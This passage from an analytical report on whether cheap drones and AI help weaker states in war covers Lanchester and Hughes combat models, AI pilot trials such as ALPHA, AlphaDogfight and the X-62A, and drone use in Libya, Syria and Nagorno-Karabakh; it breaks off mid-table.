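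Production also limits how many interceptors a defender can buy, which this section has so far ignored. Lockheed Martin made about 600 Patriot interceptors in 2025 and hopes to reach 2,000 a year by 2027, according to Horowitz and Kahn. At $4 million each, the 2025 output cost about $2.4 billion. The United States could afford many times that number, but the missiles have to be built first. If Russia met its target of 1,000 Geran-2 drones a day, a defender firing one Patriot at each would use up the 2025 output in under fifteen hours.

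A defender with *S* interceptors that fires *u* a day and receives *m* a day runs out after *S*/(*u* − *m*) days. For example, if a defender starts with 1,000 interceptors and fires 50 a day, the stock lasts 21 days with deliveries at the 2025 rate of about 1.6 a day, and between 22 and 23 days with deliveries at the 2027 target. More than tripling production adds less than two days, so in a short war the stock on the first day matters far more than the budget.

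When interceptors are scarce, the price of a shot also understates what the defender loses by firing it. If a Patriot can't be replaced in time, a defender that fires it at a drone won't have it for a ballistic missile next week, and interceptor drones can't stop ballistic missiles. The defender should therefore compare the target it can save now with the one it might lose later. This gives the attacker a reason to send cheap drones first, and it means that using a cheap interceptor instead of a Patriot is worth more to the defender than the difference in price.

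### Lanchester's two laws

The ratio compares one weapon with another. Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, modeled what happens when whole forces fight. He wrote in *Aircraft in Warfare* (1916) that in ancient hand-to-hand combat, a general with twice as many men could not usually get more of them into the fighting line, because each man fought one opponent. Guns let a larger force concentrate its fire on a smaller one.

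Let *A* and *B* be the numbers of weapons on each side, and let *a* and *b* be the rates at which a single weapon destroys enemy weapons. Each side's losses depend on how many enemies are shooting:

d*A*/d*t* = −*bB* and d*B*/d*t* = −*aA*

The values *aA*² and *bB*² therefore always fall by the same amount, so the side that starts with the larger one wins. This is Lanchester's square law, under which strength equals quality times number squared. Number counts twice because an extra weapon adds fire and also gives the enemy one more target.

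In one of Lanchester's examples, a force of 1,000 men fights an equally good force of 1,000 that has split in half. The united force has 866 men left after destroying the first half and 707 after destroying the second. Another example shows how little quality can make up for small numbers. If one machine gunner does the work of 16 riflemen, replacing 1,000 riflemen takes 250 machine gunners, four times as many as one might expect. The enemy has a quarter as many men to fire at, so each gunner lasts a quarter as long as a rifleman would.

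The square law requires that every weapon can reach every enemy weapon, and that weapons switch to a new target as soon as the old one is out of action. When fighters pair off in duels, the linear law applies instead, and strength is quality times number. The linear law also applies when both sides fire blindly into an area, because a larger force gives the enemy more to hit. *A Generalization of Lanchester's Model of Warfare* (2021) explains that a small increase in numbers can make up for poor skill under the square law but not under the linear law.

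### What a tenth of the budget buys

In this example, a large state has $10 billion for weapons and a small state has $1 billion. The large state buys weapons at $10 million each. The small state buys weapons that are a hundredth as effective at a hundredth of the price, $100,000 each. The table also shows what happens if the large state buys the cheap weapon. The strength figures can be compared only within a column.

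| Buyer and weapon | Number bought | Strength, square law | Strength, linear law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large state, expensive weapon | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Small state, cheap weapon | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 100 |
| Large state, cheap weapon | 100,000 | 100,000,000 | 1,000 |

Under the square law, the small state breaks even when its weapons are 100 times cheaper. This is the best mathematical argument that cheap weapons bring parity. But if the rival buys the same cheap weapons, its strength becomes 100 times greater again, and the small state is much further behind than it was.

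Under the linear law, both weapons give the same strength per dollar, so the gap is 10 whichever one the large state buys. To break even, the small state would need weapons 1,000 times cheaper. The square law therefore makes cheap weapons more attractive to a small state, but also more dangerous to it if the rival copies them.

The large state could match all 10,000 of the small state's weapons with a tenth of its budget and still have $9 billion left. Whether it does so depends on choice and organization, which the equations don't capture. Horowitz and Kahn note that the United States spends less than 0.5 percent of its defense budget on fielding precise mass. At that share, a rival with a tenth of the American budget could match American spending on cheap weapons by spending 5 percent of its own.

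In this example, AI improves the quality of each drone. Suppose a terminal guidance module adds 10 percent to the price of an FPV drone. The army can then afford about 9 percent fewer drones, so under the square law the module has to raise each drone's effectiveness by at least 21 percent to be worth buying. Under the linear law, 10 percent is enough. A module that doubled the hit rate would easily meet either threshold, but that gain would still be much smaller than the hundredfold difference in price, and the enemy could buy the module too.

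### Which law fits drones

Actual fights can fall between the two laws. *On a stochastic version of Lanchester's model of combat* (2019) includes a family of equations in which small forces follow the square law, but the outcome gradually moves toward the linear law as forces grow past a saturation point. Drones could plausibly reach such a point. If an army already has 500 FPV drones over a road with 20 vehicles, another 500 will have little left to hit.

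Some evidence on fights between drones comes from simulations in *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems* (Clark, Mudrik and colleagues, 2026), in which one swarm attacked a valuable target while another tried to stop it. The number of defenders needed rose in direct proportion to the number of attackers, but only as about the 0.6 power of the ratio of the attackers' rate of fire to the defenders'. Doubling the attackers' rate of fire therefore required about 50 percent more defenders. The square law would give a power of 0.5 and the linear law a power of 1. In these simulations, numbers mattered more than quality, much as Lanchester expected.

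The defending drones still needed a minimum level of quality. When their weapons' range was too short, the attacking swarm was equivalent to one 10 to 100 times larger. Range above that minimum can also be worth paying for. Clark and colleagues describe a planner who faces 50 attackers and can buy either defenders with twice the rate of fire or defenders with 50 percent more range. Under their fitted formula, the planner needs about 99 of the faster-firing drones or 83 of the longer-range ones, so the longer-range drone is the better buy if it costs less than about 1.2 times as much as the other.

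Software also mattered. In one run, 40 attackers fought 40 defenders with identical weapons. Only the attackers had a rule that made them fly around their opponents, and they destroyed all 40 defenders and the target. Because the two swarms had equal numbers and hardware, this is one of the few results that separate the effect of autonomy from that of price. However, Clark and colleagues did not test the results on real drones, and the swarm battle did not include jamming.

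### Salvos and first strikes

Lanchester's weapons keep firing until the enemy destroys them, but a Shahed strikes once. Wayne Hughes, a retired US Navy captain who taught at the Naval Postgraduate School, wrote equations for weapons that arrive in bursts. Hughes (1992), in *The Value of Warship Attributes in Missile Combat*, considered *A* ships that each fire *α* well-aimed missiles at *B* enemy ships. Each enemy ship can shoot down *d* missiles, and it takes *s* hits to put one out of action. The number of *B* ships lost to a single salvo is

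Δ*B* = (*αA* − *dB*)/*s*

The same equation with the sides reversed gives *A*'s losses. Hughes assumes that both fleets are in range, that missiles spread evenly over the targets, and that defenses stop every missile until they reach their limit and none after that.

The last assumption creates a threshold. If a base can shoot down 80 drones at once, an attack by 100 drones scores 20 hits and an attack by 120 scores 40. The extra 20 Shaheds, costing $700,000 in total, double the damage. Real defenses let some drones through before reaching their limit, and they fail less suddenly. Horowitz and Kahn report that defenders in Ukraine can often stop up to 80 percent of a drone barrage. If that share stayed at 80 percent, the larger attack would score only 24 hits. The threshold is most realistic when the defender runs out of interceptors or can't track any more targets.

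Hughes found that numbers were a fleet's most consistently useful attribute. To match a fleet twice its size, a fleet needs ships that are twice as good at striking, defending and surviving hits. But when missiles are powerful and ships fragile, the smaller fleet can overcome its disadvantage by striking first. In Hughes's example, three aircraft carriers face two, and each carrier's planes can disable one enemy carrier. If the three strike first, they disable both opponents and lose nothing, but if the two strike first, only one of the three remains. Had they fought with continuous gunfire, the larger force would have won and lost the equivalent of about three quarters of a carrier.

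This supports the idea that a weaker state could cripple a stronger fleet or air force, provided it finds the targets first. Hughes multiplies striking power by a scouting score between 0 and 1 in an extended version of the model. AI that sorts images and signals could raise that score, though scouting matters less when the targets don't move.

As both sides buy more weapons, the advantage may move from attacker to defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, compare defense to building a wall. A wall along half a border is nearly useless because the attacker can go around it, but a wall twice as long closes the border. More spending by both sides first helps the attacker exploit gaps, then helps the defender close them. Garfinkel and Dafoe think this pattern could hold for drone swarms but probably not for missile defense. If they are right, a large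 state that could afford cheap interceptors everywhere might recover much of the advantage it lost to the first waves of cheap drones, though it would also have more places to protect.

### Davis on drones and mass

*Drones and the Changing Character of War* (Davis, 2025) combines both kinds of model. Erik Davis, a US Army special operations colonel, argues that soldiers still need mass to take or hold ground but that massing now gets them killed. He calls this the "mass effect".

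Davis applies each model to a different part of the battlefield. Where the enemy's drones can still find and hit troops, Hughes's equations apply and troops should disperse. Once an attacker has suppressed those drones, Lanchester's square law applies and the attacker should concentrate quickly, take the objective, and disperse again before more drones arrive. This explains why a large army can struggle to use its numbers even when it has more of everything. But the smaller army also has to concentrate to retake ground, so the argument doesn't show that it wins.

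Davis uses the Jevons paradox to explain why there are so many drones. In the 19th century, the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient coal engines increased the demand for coal, because people found new uses for the cheaper power. Davis sees the same pattern in electronics. A GPS receiver costs 0.13 percent of what it did in 1980, and other sensors have also become small and cheap. AI is secondary in this account. It helps handle the large volume of data and is increasingly used for terminal guidance.

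He adds the Red Queen effect, in which each side's improvement drives the other to improve, so no advantage lasts. Together, the two ideas predict more drones and shorter-lived advantages. They do not by themselves favor small states, and Davis asks what will happen if China starts to mass-produce military drones.

Davis's cost comparisons are weaker than the theory. For the price of one Javelin, an American anti-tank missile, an army can build more than 130 FPV drones. He reasons that even if only one in ten succeeds, the army gets 13 times the effect. This treats an FPV hit as equal to a Javelin hit and leaves out the cost of drone crews, the kind of support that Gilli and Gilli emphasize. He also compares a Houthi drone with the SM-3, an interceptor costing more than $15 million, and gets a cost ratio of at least 750 to 1. But the SM-3 hits ballistic missiles above the atmosphere, so it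 could not engage a low-flying drone.

### What the equations leave out

A simple naval model can reproduce a past battle if one knows which ships fought, when they opened fire and how often they hit. Hughes draws this lesson from US Navy lieutenant Thomas Beall's study of 14 battles, and adds that without this information no model, however detailed, can predict the result. He also reports a broad consensus that the square law fits land battles poorly. Defenders use terrain and prepared positions, and fire can win by pinning soldiers down without killing them.

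Geography also affects how much of its military budget a state can use in a war. A large state with commitments around the world may bring only a tenth of its weapons to a particular war, which under the square law gives it a hundredth of its full strength. Distance can protect such a state too, because a Shahed launched from Iran, with a range of 2,000 kilometers, can hit American bases in the Gulf but cannot reach the United States.

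Electronic warfare can affect every drone of one type at once. If jamming makes drones a tenth as effective, the attacker needs about three times as many to restore its strength under the square law, and ten times as many under the linear law. Terminal guidance can prevent this loss, but neither gains nor losses in effectiveness last long. Davis reports that Russia and Ukraine often adapt to each other's changes in less than 12 weeks, so a calculation made at the start of a campaign may be wrong by the end.

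The standard Lanchester calculation continues until one side has no forces left, but governments usually stop fighting earlier. Lanchester knew that morale could change the result and thought no equation could capture it. For example, neither side's budget would have shown that Iran was willing to absorb heavy damage in 2026.

Finally, the basic equations give each side a fixed number of weapons at the start. In a long war both sides keep building weapons, and their production rates can differ enormously. Davis compares total US output of 155-millimeter artillery shells, 50,000 a month, with the output of one Ukrainian company that makes more than 30,000 drones a month. Replacement on that scale can matter more than the result of any one exchange, provided the factories survive and there are still crews to fly the drones.

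## Air combat tests: AI pilots in simulators and real aircraft

Lanchester's equations include a number for each weapon's quality. When software flies the weapon, that number depends partly on the software's skill. Over the past decade, researchers have measured this skill by having AI fight human pilots, first in simulators and then in real jets.

One of the earliest results seems to offer the most to poor states. In October 2015, a program called ALPHA fought Gene Lee, a retired US Air Force colonel, in simulated air combat. Reilly (2016) reported in *Beyond video games*, a University of Cincinnati press release, that Lee never scored a kill and that ALPHA shot him down every time. DSIAC, a Pentagon information center, added in *Genetic Fuzzy Tree AI Beats Tactical Experts in Combat Simulations* (2016) that ALPHA used no more processing power than a Raspberry Pi, a small computer that sells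 for as little as $35. If software running on such cheap hardware can beat an expert, a poor air force might hope to win in the air without paying for years of pilot training.

### How a genetic fuzzy tree works

Nick Ernest worked on the method behind ALPHA as a doctoral student in Cincinnati. He then founded the company Psibernetix, which built ALPHA with the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL). ALPHA's immediate purpose was to give pilots a tougher opponent to train against.

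ALPHA uses fuzzy logic, according to Ernest and Cohen's *Genetic Fuzzy based Artificial Intelligence for Unmanned Combat Aerial Vehicle Control* (2016). Fuzzy logic turns measurements into descriptions such as "far away" or "very threatening" and applies if-then rules to them. A description can be partly true, so the response can change gradually as an enemy gets closer. One rule tells an aircraft to fire if the launch computer's confidence in the shot is moderate and its side's shots have been very accurate so far.

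The difficulty is the number of rules. ALPHA uses more than 150 inputs, including positions, speeds and estimated missile ranges. With 150 inputs and three possible descriptions for each, a single rule set covering every combination would need 3¹⁵⁰ rules, or about 4 × 10⁷¹.

A fuzzy tree avoids this by splitting the problem into small decisions, each with its own rule set. To judge how much danger an aircraft is in, for example, one rule set combines the distance to an enemy with the altitudes of both aircraft into an "effective range". Another combines that range with the enemy's direction and rate of turn to give a danger score from 0 to 100 percent. With three descriptions per input, the two sets need 27 rules each, or 54 in total, while a single set with all five inputs would need 243. Other parts of the tree use the score to decide when to dodge or to fire in self-defense. But a tree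 can miss interactions between inputs that its designers put on different branches.

The "genetic" part is simulated evolution. A training program creates many random versions of ALPHA, has each one fight simulated battles, and combines the rules of the best performers to make the next generation. It scores each version on kills, wasted missiles and lost aircraft, and deducts points for danger, so a version that wins safely ranks above one that barely survives. The designers can also write rules by hand, and Lee's tactical advice went directly into ALPHA. All this training, usually the expensive part of AI, ran on a $500 PC.

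### What the fight against Lee tested

In the scenario that Ernest and Cohen describe, ALPHA defended a coastline against two aircraft approaching from 54 nautical miles away. All six aircraft had the same flight performance.

| | ALPHA's side | Human side |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 4 | 2 |
| Missiles on each aircraft | 4 medium-range | 4 long-range and 4 short-range |
| Support from a long-range radar plane | No | Yes |

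ALPHA was not given the number of enemies it faced. It had to rely on the sensors on its own aircraft, and the simulation added noise and occasional failures to their data. In these respects the test was more realistic than some later ones.

ALPHA usually had more aircraft, partly to make up for its weaker missiles and radar coverage. The extra aircraft were a large advantage. Under Lanchester's square law, they would quadruple ALPHA's fighting strength, though missile combat may not follow that law.

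But Lee easily beat the red side when AFRL's older program controlled it, so numbers alone don't explain the result. Better software seems to have turned a losing side into a winning one, which is an effect of AI, not of price or numbers. The paper doesn't report results for skilled humans flying the four red aircraft, so we don't know whether ALPHA was better than they would have been.

The evidence is also thin. Ernest and Cohen mention "repeated attempts" but don't say how many engagements there were, and they name only one human opponent, Lee. He had helped develop ALPHA's tactics and co-wrote the paper, so the people who built ALPHA also ran and reported the test. They called the results preliminary and wrote that their in-house interface gave human operators a "modest, but reasonable, amount of control" over the two blue aircraft, which may have put humans at a disadvantage. Reilly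 reports that ALPHA later beat other experts even when its aircraft were slower and less agile, but gives no scores.

The original paper does not mention the $35 computer. It reports that ALPHA ran on one 3.2 GHz core of a desktop processor and updated its plan for four aircraft every 6.5 milliseconds. Design News' *AI Beats Elite Fighter Pilots, Can Run on a Raspberry Pi* (2016) reports that the study used the $500 PC, and that the university said a Raspberry Pi would also be enough. Either computer costs a tiny fraction of the price of a fighter jet. Ernest was more modest than the headlines, telling WVXU, a Cincinnati radio station, that ALPHA was "just a very high-tech controller for a very specific problem".

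### The AlphaDogfight Trials

DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, ran a larger and more public test in 2020. Eight teams wrote software to fly a simulated F-16 in one-on-one gun fights. According to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020), the teams ranged from major defense contractors to a four-person firm and had less than a year to prepare.

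DeMay, White and colleagues (2022), who helped run the contest at Johns Hopkins University, report in *AlphaDogfight Trials* that Heron Systems, a small company from Maryland, beat Aurora 17 to 2 in a semifinal and Lockheed Martin 16 to 4 in the final. Heron's AI then won all five fights against "Banger", an F-16 pilot who had graduated from the Air Force's elite weapons course. Lockheed's AI also beat a graduate of that course 5 to 0, according to Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021) in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*.

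Both sides flew the same simulated aircraft in equal numbers, so the outcome depended on the pilots and the conditions. This makes AlphaDogfight a cleaner test of AI skill than ALPHA's fight against Lee. It also means that it did not test whether skilled software in a cheap aircraft could beat a human in an expensive one.

The conditions also favored the AI. According to Pope and colleagues, the simulator gave each program its opponent's position, speed and attitude without sensor noise, and the programs could act on this 50 times a second. DeMay and colleagues list this "perfect state information" among the contest's unrealistic features. The AI also did damage whenever its opponent was 500 to 3,000 feet away and inside a two-degree cone in front of its aircraft's nose, so it didn't have to hit anything with a bullet.

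Heron's AI exploited these rules by flying straight at its opponents and aiming very precisely. Georgia Tech's research institute, GTRI, which also competed, points out that fighter pilots rarely use such head-on shots and don't normally train in virtual reality, which Banger had to use. The AI had not yet learned the safety rules that human pilots follow, according to The Washington Times (2024). Banger lasted longer in the fifth fight, when he used aggressive turns to get past the first head-on passes, so he may have been learning how to fight the AI. Five fights are also a small sample. An AI with only a 55 percent chance of winning each fight would win all five about one time in twenty.

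Lockheed's team also found that simulated skill can be fragile. The same AI's outputs differed by about one part in a million between types of graphics processor, and over thousands of decisions these differences sometimes grew large enough to turn a win into a loss. The team fixed this by cutting off the extra decimal places. Dan Javorsek, who managed the program for DARPA, was blunt about the limits of simulation, saying that "modeling and simulation is doomed to succeed" (The Next Web, 2020).

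### From the simulator to a real F-16

DARPA next put AI in the X-62A, a heavily modified F-16 the Air Force uses for experiments. AI pilots flew it on 12 test flights in December 2022 against simulated opponents, according to AFRL. A tester quoted by DARPA (2023) said the team had no major problems but found some differences from the simulator.

In September 2023 the X-62A began flying dogfights against an F-16 flown by a human pilot. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. Safety pilots were aboard the X-62A throughout and never had to take over during the dogfights.

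These flights used a real aircraft and a real human opponent, but there is no public score to compare with Heron's 5-0 result. The Washington Times reported that neither AFRL nor DARPA would say who won. The flights are good evidence that AI can fly a dogfight safely, but they don't show how often it would win.

Real flight also requires protective software that simulators don't need. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes a program that adjusts commands to keep the X-62A within set limits. The program passed all 14 tests in September 2024, including some in which a human pilot tried to break the limits.

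Removing the AI's perfect information took longer. In April 2026, the X-62A used an infrared sensor to find and intercept a T-38 jet trainer, completing 27 intercepts in eight flights. Lockheed Martin, which supplied the sensor, said earlier tests had relied more heavily on simulated target data (Ryan, 2026, *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts*). The T-38 served as a target, so the intercepts tested whether the AI could act on data from a real sensor, but not whether it could outfight a pilot.

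### Long-range combat and uncrewed jets

AI now routinely flies mock dogfights within visual range, and DARPA's next step is combat beyond it, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*. At those longer distances, pilots can't rely on gunnery and have to decide from incomplete radar data when to launch missiles, evade or leave.

The Air Force has converted several standard F-16s for this work under a program called VENOM. A human pilot stays aboard and can switch the AI on or off. D'Urso (2026) reported in July, in *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification*, that the first flights came two years after the modifications began. James Valpiani, who managed the program, told DARPA (2026) that "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI would perform in the confusion of war and how far people could trust it.

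In November 2026, Halldale Group's *AI Agent Flies Fighter in Combat Trials* reported that Sweden's Saab had also flown its own AI on a Gripen E, an operational fighter, in scenarios beyond visual range. The AI had trained for millions of simulated flight hours. The report gives no details about opponents or scores, but the test shows that a country of about ten million people can put this kind of software into a front-line jet. Sweden is unusually well equipped for a small country, though. Saab builds the Gripen and helped found the Swedish venture that supplies its computing power.

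The aircraft closest to the cheap, AI-flown force that ALPHA seemed to promise are collaborative combat aircraft, or "loyal wingman" drones. *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test* (Singsit, 2026) reports that in October 2026 a US Air Force F-22 pilot directed one of them, Anduril's YFQ-44A, in flight. On October 26, two of these drones practiced coordinated air combat over Nevada (Καραϊωσηφίδης, 2026, *FQ-44A Fury*). *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) describes this as the first time such drones had flown beyond-visual-range tactics in formation. Software from the company Shield AI flew both aircraft. Moving from one aircraft to two matters because earlier AI research had concentrated on duels, but it is still far from a large air battle.

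Other countries are working on similar aircraft. Turkey's Kızılelma, an uncrewed jet from the maker of the TB2, shot down a target drone with a radar-guided missile in November 2025. That test was better evidence of how well the radar and missile worked than of how well the software could fight. In China, researchers reported in 2023 that a small AI-flown drone had beaten one flown by a human on the ground.

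All of these jets cost far more than a Shahed. Frank Kendall, US Air Force Secretary until January 2025, expected a collaborative combat aircraft to cost a quarter to a third as much as an F-35, or very roughly $20 million to $30 million. Even at $20 million, one would cost as much as about 570 Shaheds at $35,000 each.

### Cheap software still needs an aircraft

Concluding from ALPHA's victory that poor states can win in the air means assuming that a poor state can supply everything the software needs and that its richer opponent won't use similar software.

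The software itself seems to spread easily. *Autonomous Agent for Beyond Visual Range Air Combat* (Dantas, Maximo and Yoneyama, 2023) describes an AI for simulated long-range combat developed at research institutes in Brazil. *Fuzzy logic based air-to-air combat algorithm for unmanned air vehicles* (2022), from Turkey, reports simulations of a program that uses fuzzy logic, as ALPHA does. AlphaDogfight's flight model was open-source, so anyone could download it.

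Adapting an AI to a particular aircraft is harder. *BVR Sim* (2026) presents an open air-combat simulator. In one experiment, an AI trained only on a simulated F-16 flew four other simulated aircraft against an opponent that followed fixed rules. It won 45.5 percent of its fights with flight controls adjusted for each aircraft, but only 13.2 percent with the F-16's settings. A state that copied an American AI pilot would therefore need an accurate model of its own aircraft, which takes flight data. *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* (2026) describes such data as scarce, costly to gather and often classified. Air forces with more aircraft, instruments and test ranges can collect more of it.

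The tests are also expensive. Kohler quotes an AFRL official who credited "multi-million dollar investments" for the X-62A demonstration. Those investments paid for modifications to an F-16 that the Air Force already owned. A poor state would also have to obtain the jet, engine, radar and missiles, which ALPHA's simulation provided for free.

ALPHA's designers gave it twice as many aircraft as its opponent to compensate for shorter-range missiles and the lack of a radar plane. A poor air force would often have the same disadvantages without the extra aircraft. If both sides had equally good software, the outcome would depend even more on who could detect the enemy first, shoot from farther away and replace losses, all of which cost money.

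In air combat, a rich opponent is especially unlikely to go without AI pilot software. The US Air Force helped develop ALPHA and DARPA paid for AlphaDogfight, so the richest air force in the world had access to this technology from the start. After winning AlphaDogfight, Heron told Janes it wanted a bigger part in Skyborg, a US Air Force program for drones cheap enough to risk losing in combat.

### Small teams and pilot training

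People who think AI helps weaker states can reply that small teams have repeatedly done better than large ones. Ernest's company produced a strong version of ALPHA within months. Heron beat Lockheed Martin, and PhysicsAI, another newcomer to defense work, finished in the top four. These results suggest that a state needs only a few talented people to write a good AI pilot, and they fit Horowitz's dual-use scenario.

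But Heron did not have to build everything it needed. Johns Hopkins supplied the simulator and a series of practice opponents, some of which used advanced AI, according to DeMay and colleagues. They took Lockheed's second place as a sign that big companies could also develop the technology quickly. A contest between companies working for the same government can't show that a small state would beat a large one. The small state would have to provide the simulator, the test aircraft and the money to keep improving the software after the contest.

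Training a fighter pilot takes years, so an air force that loses one can't quickly find a replacement. But it can copy an AI pilot onto every aircraft it owns, and lose an aircraft without losing the pilot's skill. Wealthy air forces have long given their pilots more flying hours and more realistic exercises, an important advantage that AI could remove. The gain would be greatest for a state with decent aircraft but few good pilots.

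Yet a shortage of pilots can also limit rich air forces. If software can do the flying, a rich state can use as many combat aircraft as it can buy, arm and maintain. Some of its fighter pilots may resist the change, but once it happened, the state could still buy more aircraft than a poorer one. AI pilots could therefore help middle powers such as Sweden and Turkey defend their airspace and make them harder to attack, without bringing them level with the United States or China.

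Very poor states may get more from AI in small drones that they can already afford, especially interceptors. Here too, moving from simulation to flight is difficult. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) describes an AI that learned in simulation to steer a small drone into a target, then struggled in its first real flights. To find out whether the AI was flying badly or failing to detect the target properly, the researchers gave it the coordinates of a virtual target. It could then intercept, which suggests that it flew well enough and that perception may have been the problem. In some earlier flights, the data link also caused problems because it sent 10 to 20 updates a second, while the AI had trained with 40 to 50.

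## Comparative studies of drone wars before 2022

Test flights don't include an enemy who is trying to win, so researchers have also compared real wars in which one or both sides flew drones. Until Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, they mostly studied MALE drones such as the Bayraktar TB2.

By 2016, almost a dozen states had armed drones. In *Separating Fact from Fiction in the Debate over Drone Proliferation* (2016), Horowitz, Kreps and Fuhrmann judged that drones would rarely be "winning weapons" because air defenses could shoot them down. They summarized their reasoning in *Drone Proliferation Matters, But Not For the Reasons You Think* (2016). American drones had worked well in places such as Yemen and the tribal regions of Pakistan, where nobody had sophisticated air defenses, but a drone that flew low and slow would not last over a well-defended state. It would also be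 a poor tool for threatening such a state, since a threat works only if the attacker can carry it out.

They expected drones to matter more outside wars between states. Surveillance drones along a border could make a surprise attack harder. Armed drones could help an autocrat put down a revolt, because fewer soldiers would have to agree to fire on their fellow citizens. They limited these judgments to "current-generation" drones and said that swarms, stealth and higher speed could change these judgments.

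Within four years, drones were destroying tanks and air defenses in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh, and many commentators declared a revolution in warfare. Calcara and colleagues tested that claim against these three wars.

### Three claims and a theory of hiding and finding

Researchers took three claims from people who believed in a drone revolution and worked out what would happen in a real war if each were true.

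- **Drones favor the attacker.** Few drones should fall to air defenses, or drones should be able to strike defended territory or systematically destroy the defenses.
- **Drones help weak actors catch up.** The weaker side should rely on drones more than the stronger side does, especially when it is close to defeat.
- **Drones make close combat unnecessary.** Infantry and its skills should matter less.

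Their own theory extends the work of the political scientist Stephen Biddle on land warfare. Shortly before the First World War, guns became so deadly that troops in the open could not survive. Armies adapted by dispersing, taking cover and coordinating their movements with supporting fire. Biddle calls these techniques the "modern system" and argues that mastery of them explains who wins.

Calcara and colleagues think that since the 1960s, radar and guided missiles have forced both sides in air warfare to find the enemy without revealing themselves. Neither side can do this easily. A radar must send out signals to detect an aircraft, and the enemy can use those signals to locate the radar. An aircraft has nothing to hide behind, stands out against the sky and can't survive much damage. Israel lost fifty aircraft in the first three days of the 1973 Arab-Israeli war.

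The equipment an attacker needs depends on the defender's air defenses. Anti-aircraft guns typically reach about 6 kilometers up and shoulder-fired missiles about 3.5, so a drone that flies higher is safe from an enemy that has only these weapons. Larger missiles reach much higher but generally can't hit targets below about 1 kilometer. A defender with both types, linked to good radars, leaves few safe altitudes. The attacker then has to locate the radars, trick their operators into switching them on, and jam or destroy them before its drones can get through. This takes expensive equipment and skilled people. The theory therefore predicts that drones will help the already stronger side most.

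The choice of wars favored the opposing view, that drones had revolutionized warfare, because all three involved heavy drone use and commentators had cited them as proof. Air defenses and jamming also changed during the fighting, so readers can compare how the same drones performed against different opposition.

### Libya: Turkey changes the air defenses

General Khalifa Haftar's Libyan National Army (LNA) tried to capture Tripoli from the UN-recognized Government of National Accord (GNA). Observers recorded more than 1,040 drone strikes between April and November 2019. Foreigners made, supplied and operated all the drones. Pilots from the United Arab Emirates flew Chinese models for the LNA, and Turkish crews flew Bayraktar TB2s for the GNA.

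Haftar's LNA had better defenses at first, including Russian Pantsir short-range missile systems supplied by the Emirates. Turkey gave the GNA twelve TB2s between May and July 2019. Within months the LNA had destroyed enough of them, in the air and on the ground, to halt the GNA's drone operations. The GNA had only guns and shoulder-fired missiles, which hit some of Haftar's drones but could not stop the strikes.

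In November 2019, Turkey deployed two batteries of Hawk anti-aircraft missiles and its KORAL electronic warfare system. The missiles repeatedly shot down Haftar's drones, while KORAL jammed his air defense radars and let the TB2s return. The GNA broke the siege of Tripoli the following year. In May 2020, LNA crews got around KORAL by switching off their radars and aiming with optical sensors. They shot down several Turkish drones, but too late to affect the result.

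The GNA had failed with TB2s before it had these defenses and succeeded with TB2s afterwards. This is some of the best evidence in the study, though the thousands of Syrian fighters Turkey sent also helped on the ground.

The loss figures are harder to interpret. The GNA lost 22 of its 24 drones, and the LNA lost between a third and half of its 20 to 30. Calcara and colleagues treat such losses as evidence that drones do not give attackers an advantage. But 16 of the GNA's 22 losses came in the first half of 2020, when it was winning. An army can benefit from drones even while losing nearly all of them, as long as someone keeps replacing them.

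### Syria: small drones for the rebels, large ones for states

Rebel groups and the Islamic State flew small drones in Syria, mainly to scout or drop small bombs. In January 2018, rebels sent drones against Russia's bases at Khmeimim and Tartus. Russian missile crews destroyed seven, and electronic warfare units took control of the others. Over the next two years, Russian defenses disabled more than 150 drones. American and Turkish drones did much better against the Islamic State and Kurdish groups, which were poorly equipped to shoot them down.

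Turkey's most successful drone campaign was against the Syrian army around Idlib in early 2020. Turkey used about twenty TB2s and Anka-S drones, a similar Turkish model. Turkish forces hacked Syrian soldiers' phones to locate them and used the KORAL jamming system to blind the army's Russian-made air defenses. The drones then struck the targets or sent their coordinates to Turkish artillery. Idlib is so close to Turkey that a drone could arrive within minutes.

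Syrian soldiers then stopped using their phones and sent messages on paper, which made them harder for Turkey to track. Russian-made short-range missiles also shot down ten Turkish drones in a few days. As in Libya, the results changed when the defender changed its behavior and equipment.

The Syrian government, the Kurds, the Islamic State and other rebels all came close to collapse at some point, yet none quickly built or bought military drones to save itself. The government dropped more than 80,000 barrel bombs and used chemical weapons. Calcara and colleagues ask why anyone would use such weapons if drones were so cheap and effective. Perhaps suitable drones were not yet for sale. The Islamic State could not have bought TB2s from Turkey at any price, and no industry was yet making small attack drones by the million.

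### Nagorno-Karabakh: the richer side wins

Nagorno-Karabakh is a region that other countries recognize as part of Azerbaijan. Armenian forces had controlled it since a war in the early 1990s. Azerbaijan attacked on September 27, 2020, and won in 44 days. Videos of its drones destroying Armenian vehicles did more than anything else to spread the idea of a drone revolution.

| | Azerbaijan | Armenia |
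|---|---|---|
| Defense spending in 2000 | $141 million | $152 million |
| Defense spending in 2020 | $2.2 billion | $638 million |
| Attack drones | TB2s (number unknown) and about 240 Israeli loitering munitions | Domestic HRESH loitering munitions |
| Surveillance drones | 36 Israeli aircraft | Small domestic models and Russian Orlan-10s |
| Air defense and electronic warfare | Turkish jamming; decoys to expose radars | Mostly Soviet missiles from the 1960s and 1970s; a few newer Russian systems late in the war |
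| Recorded losses | 26 drones, including two TB2s | About 60 air defense systems and a third of its tanks |

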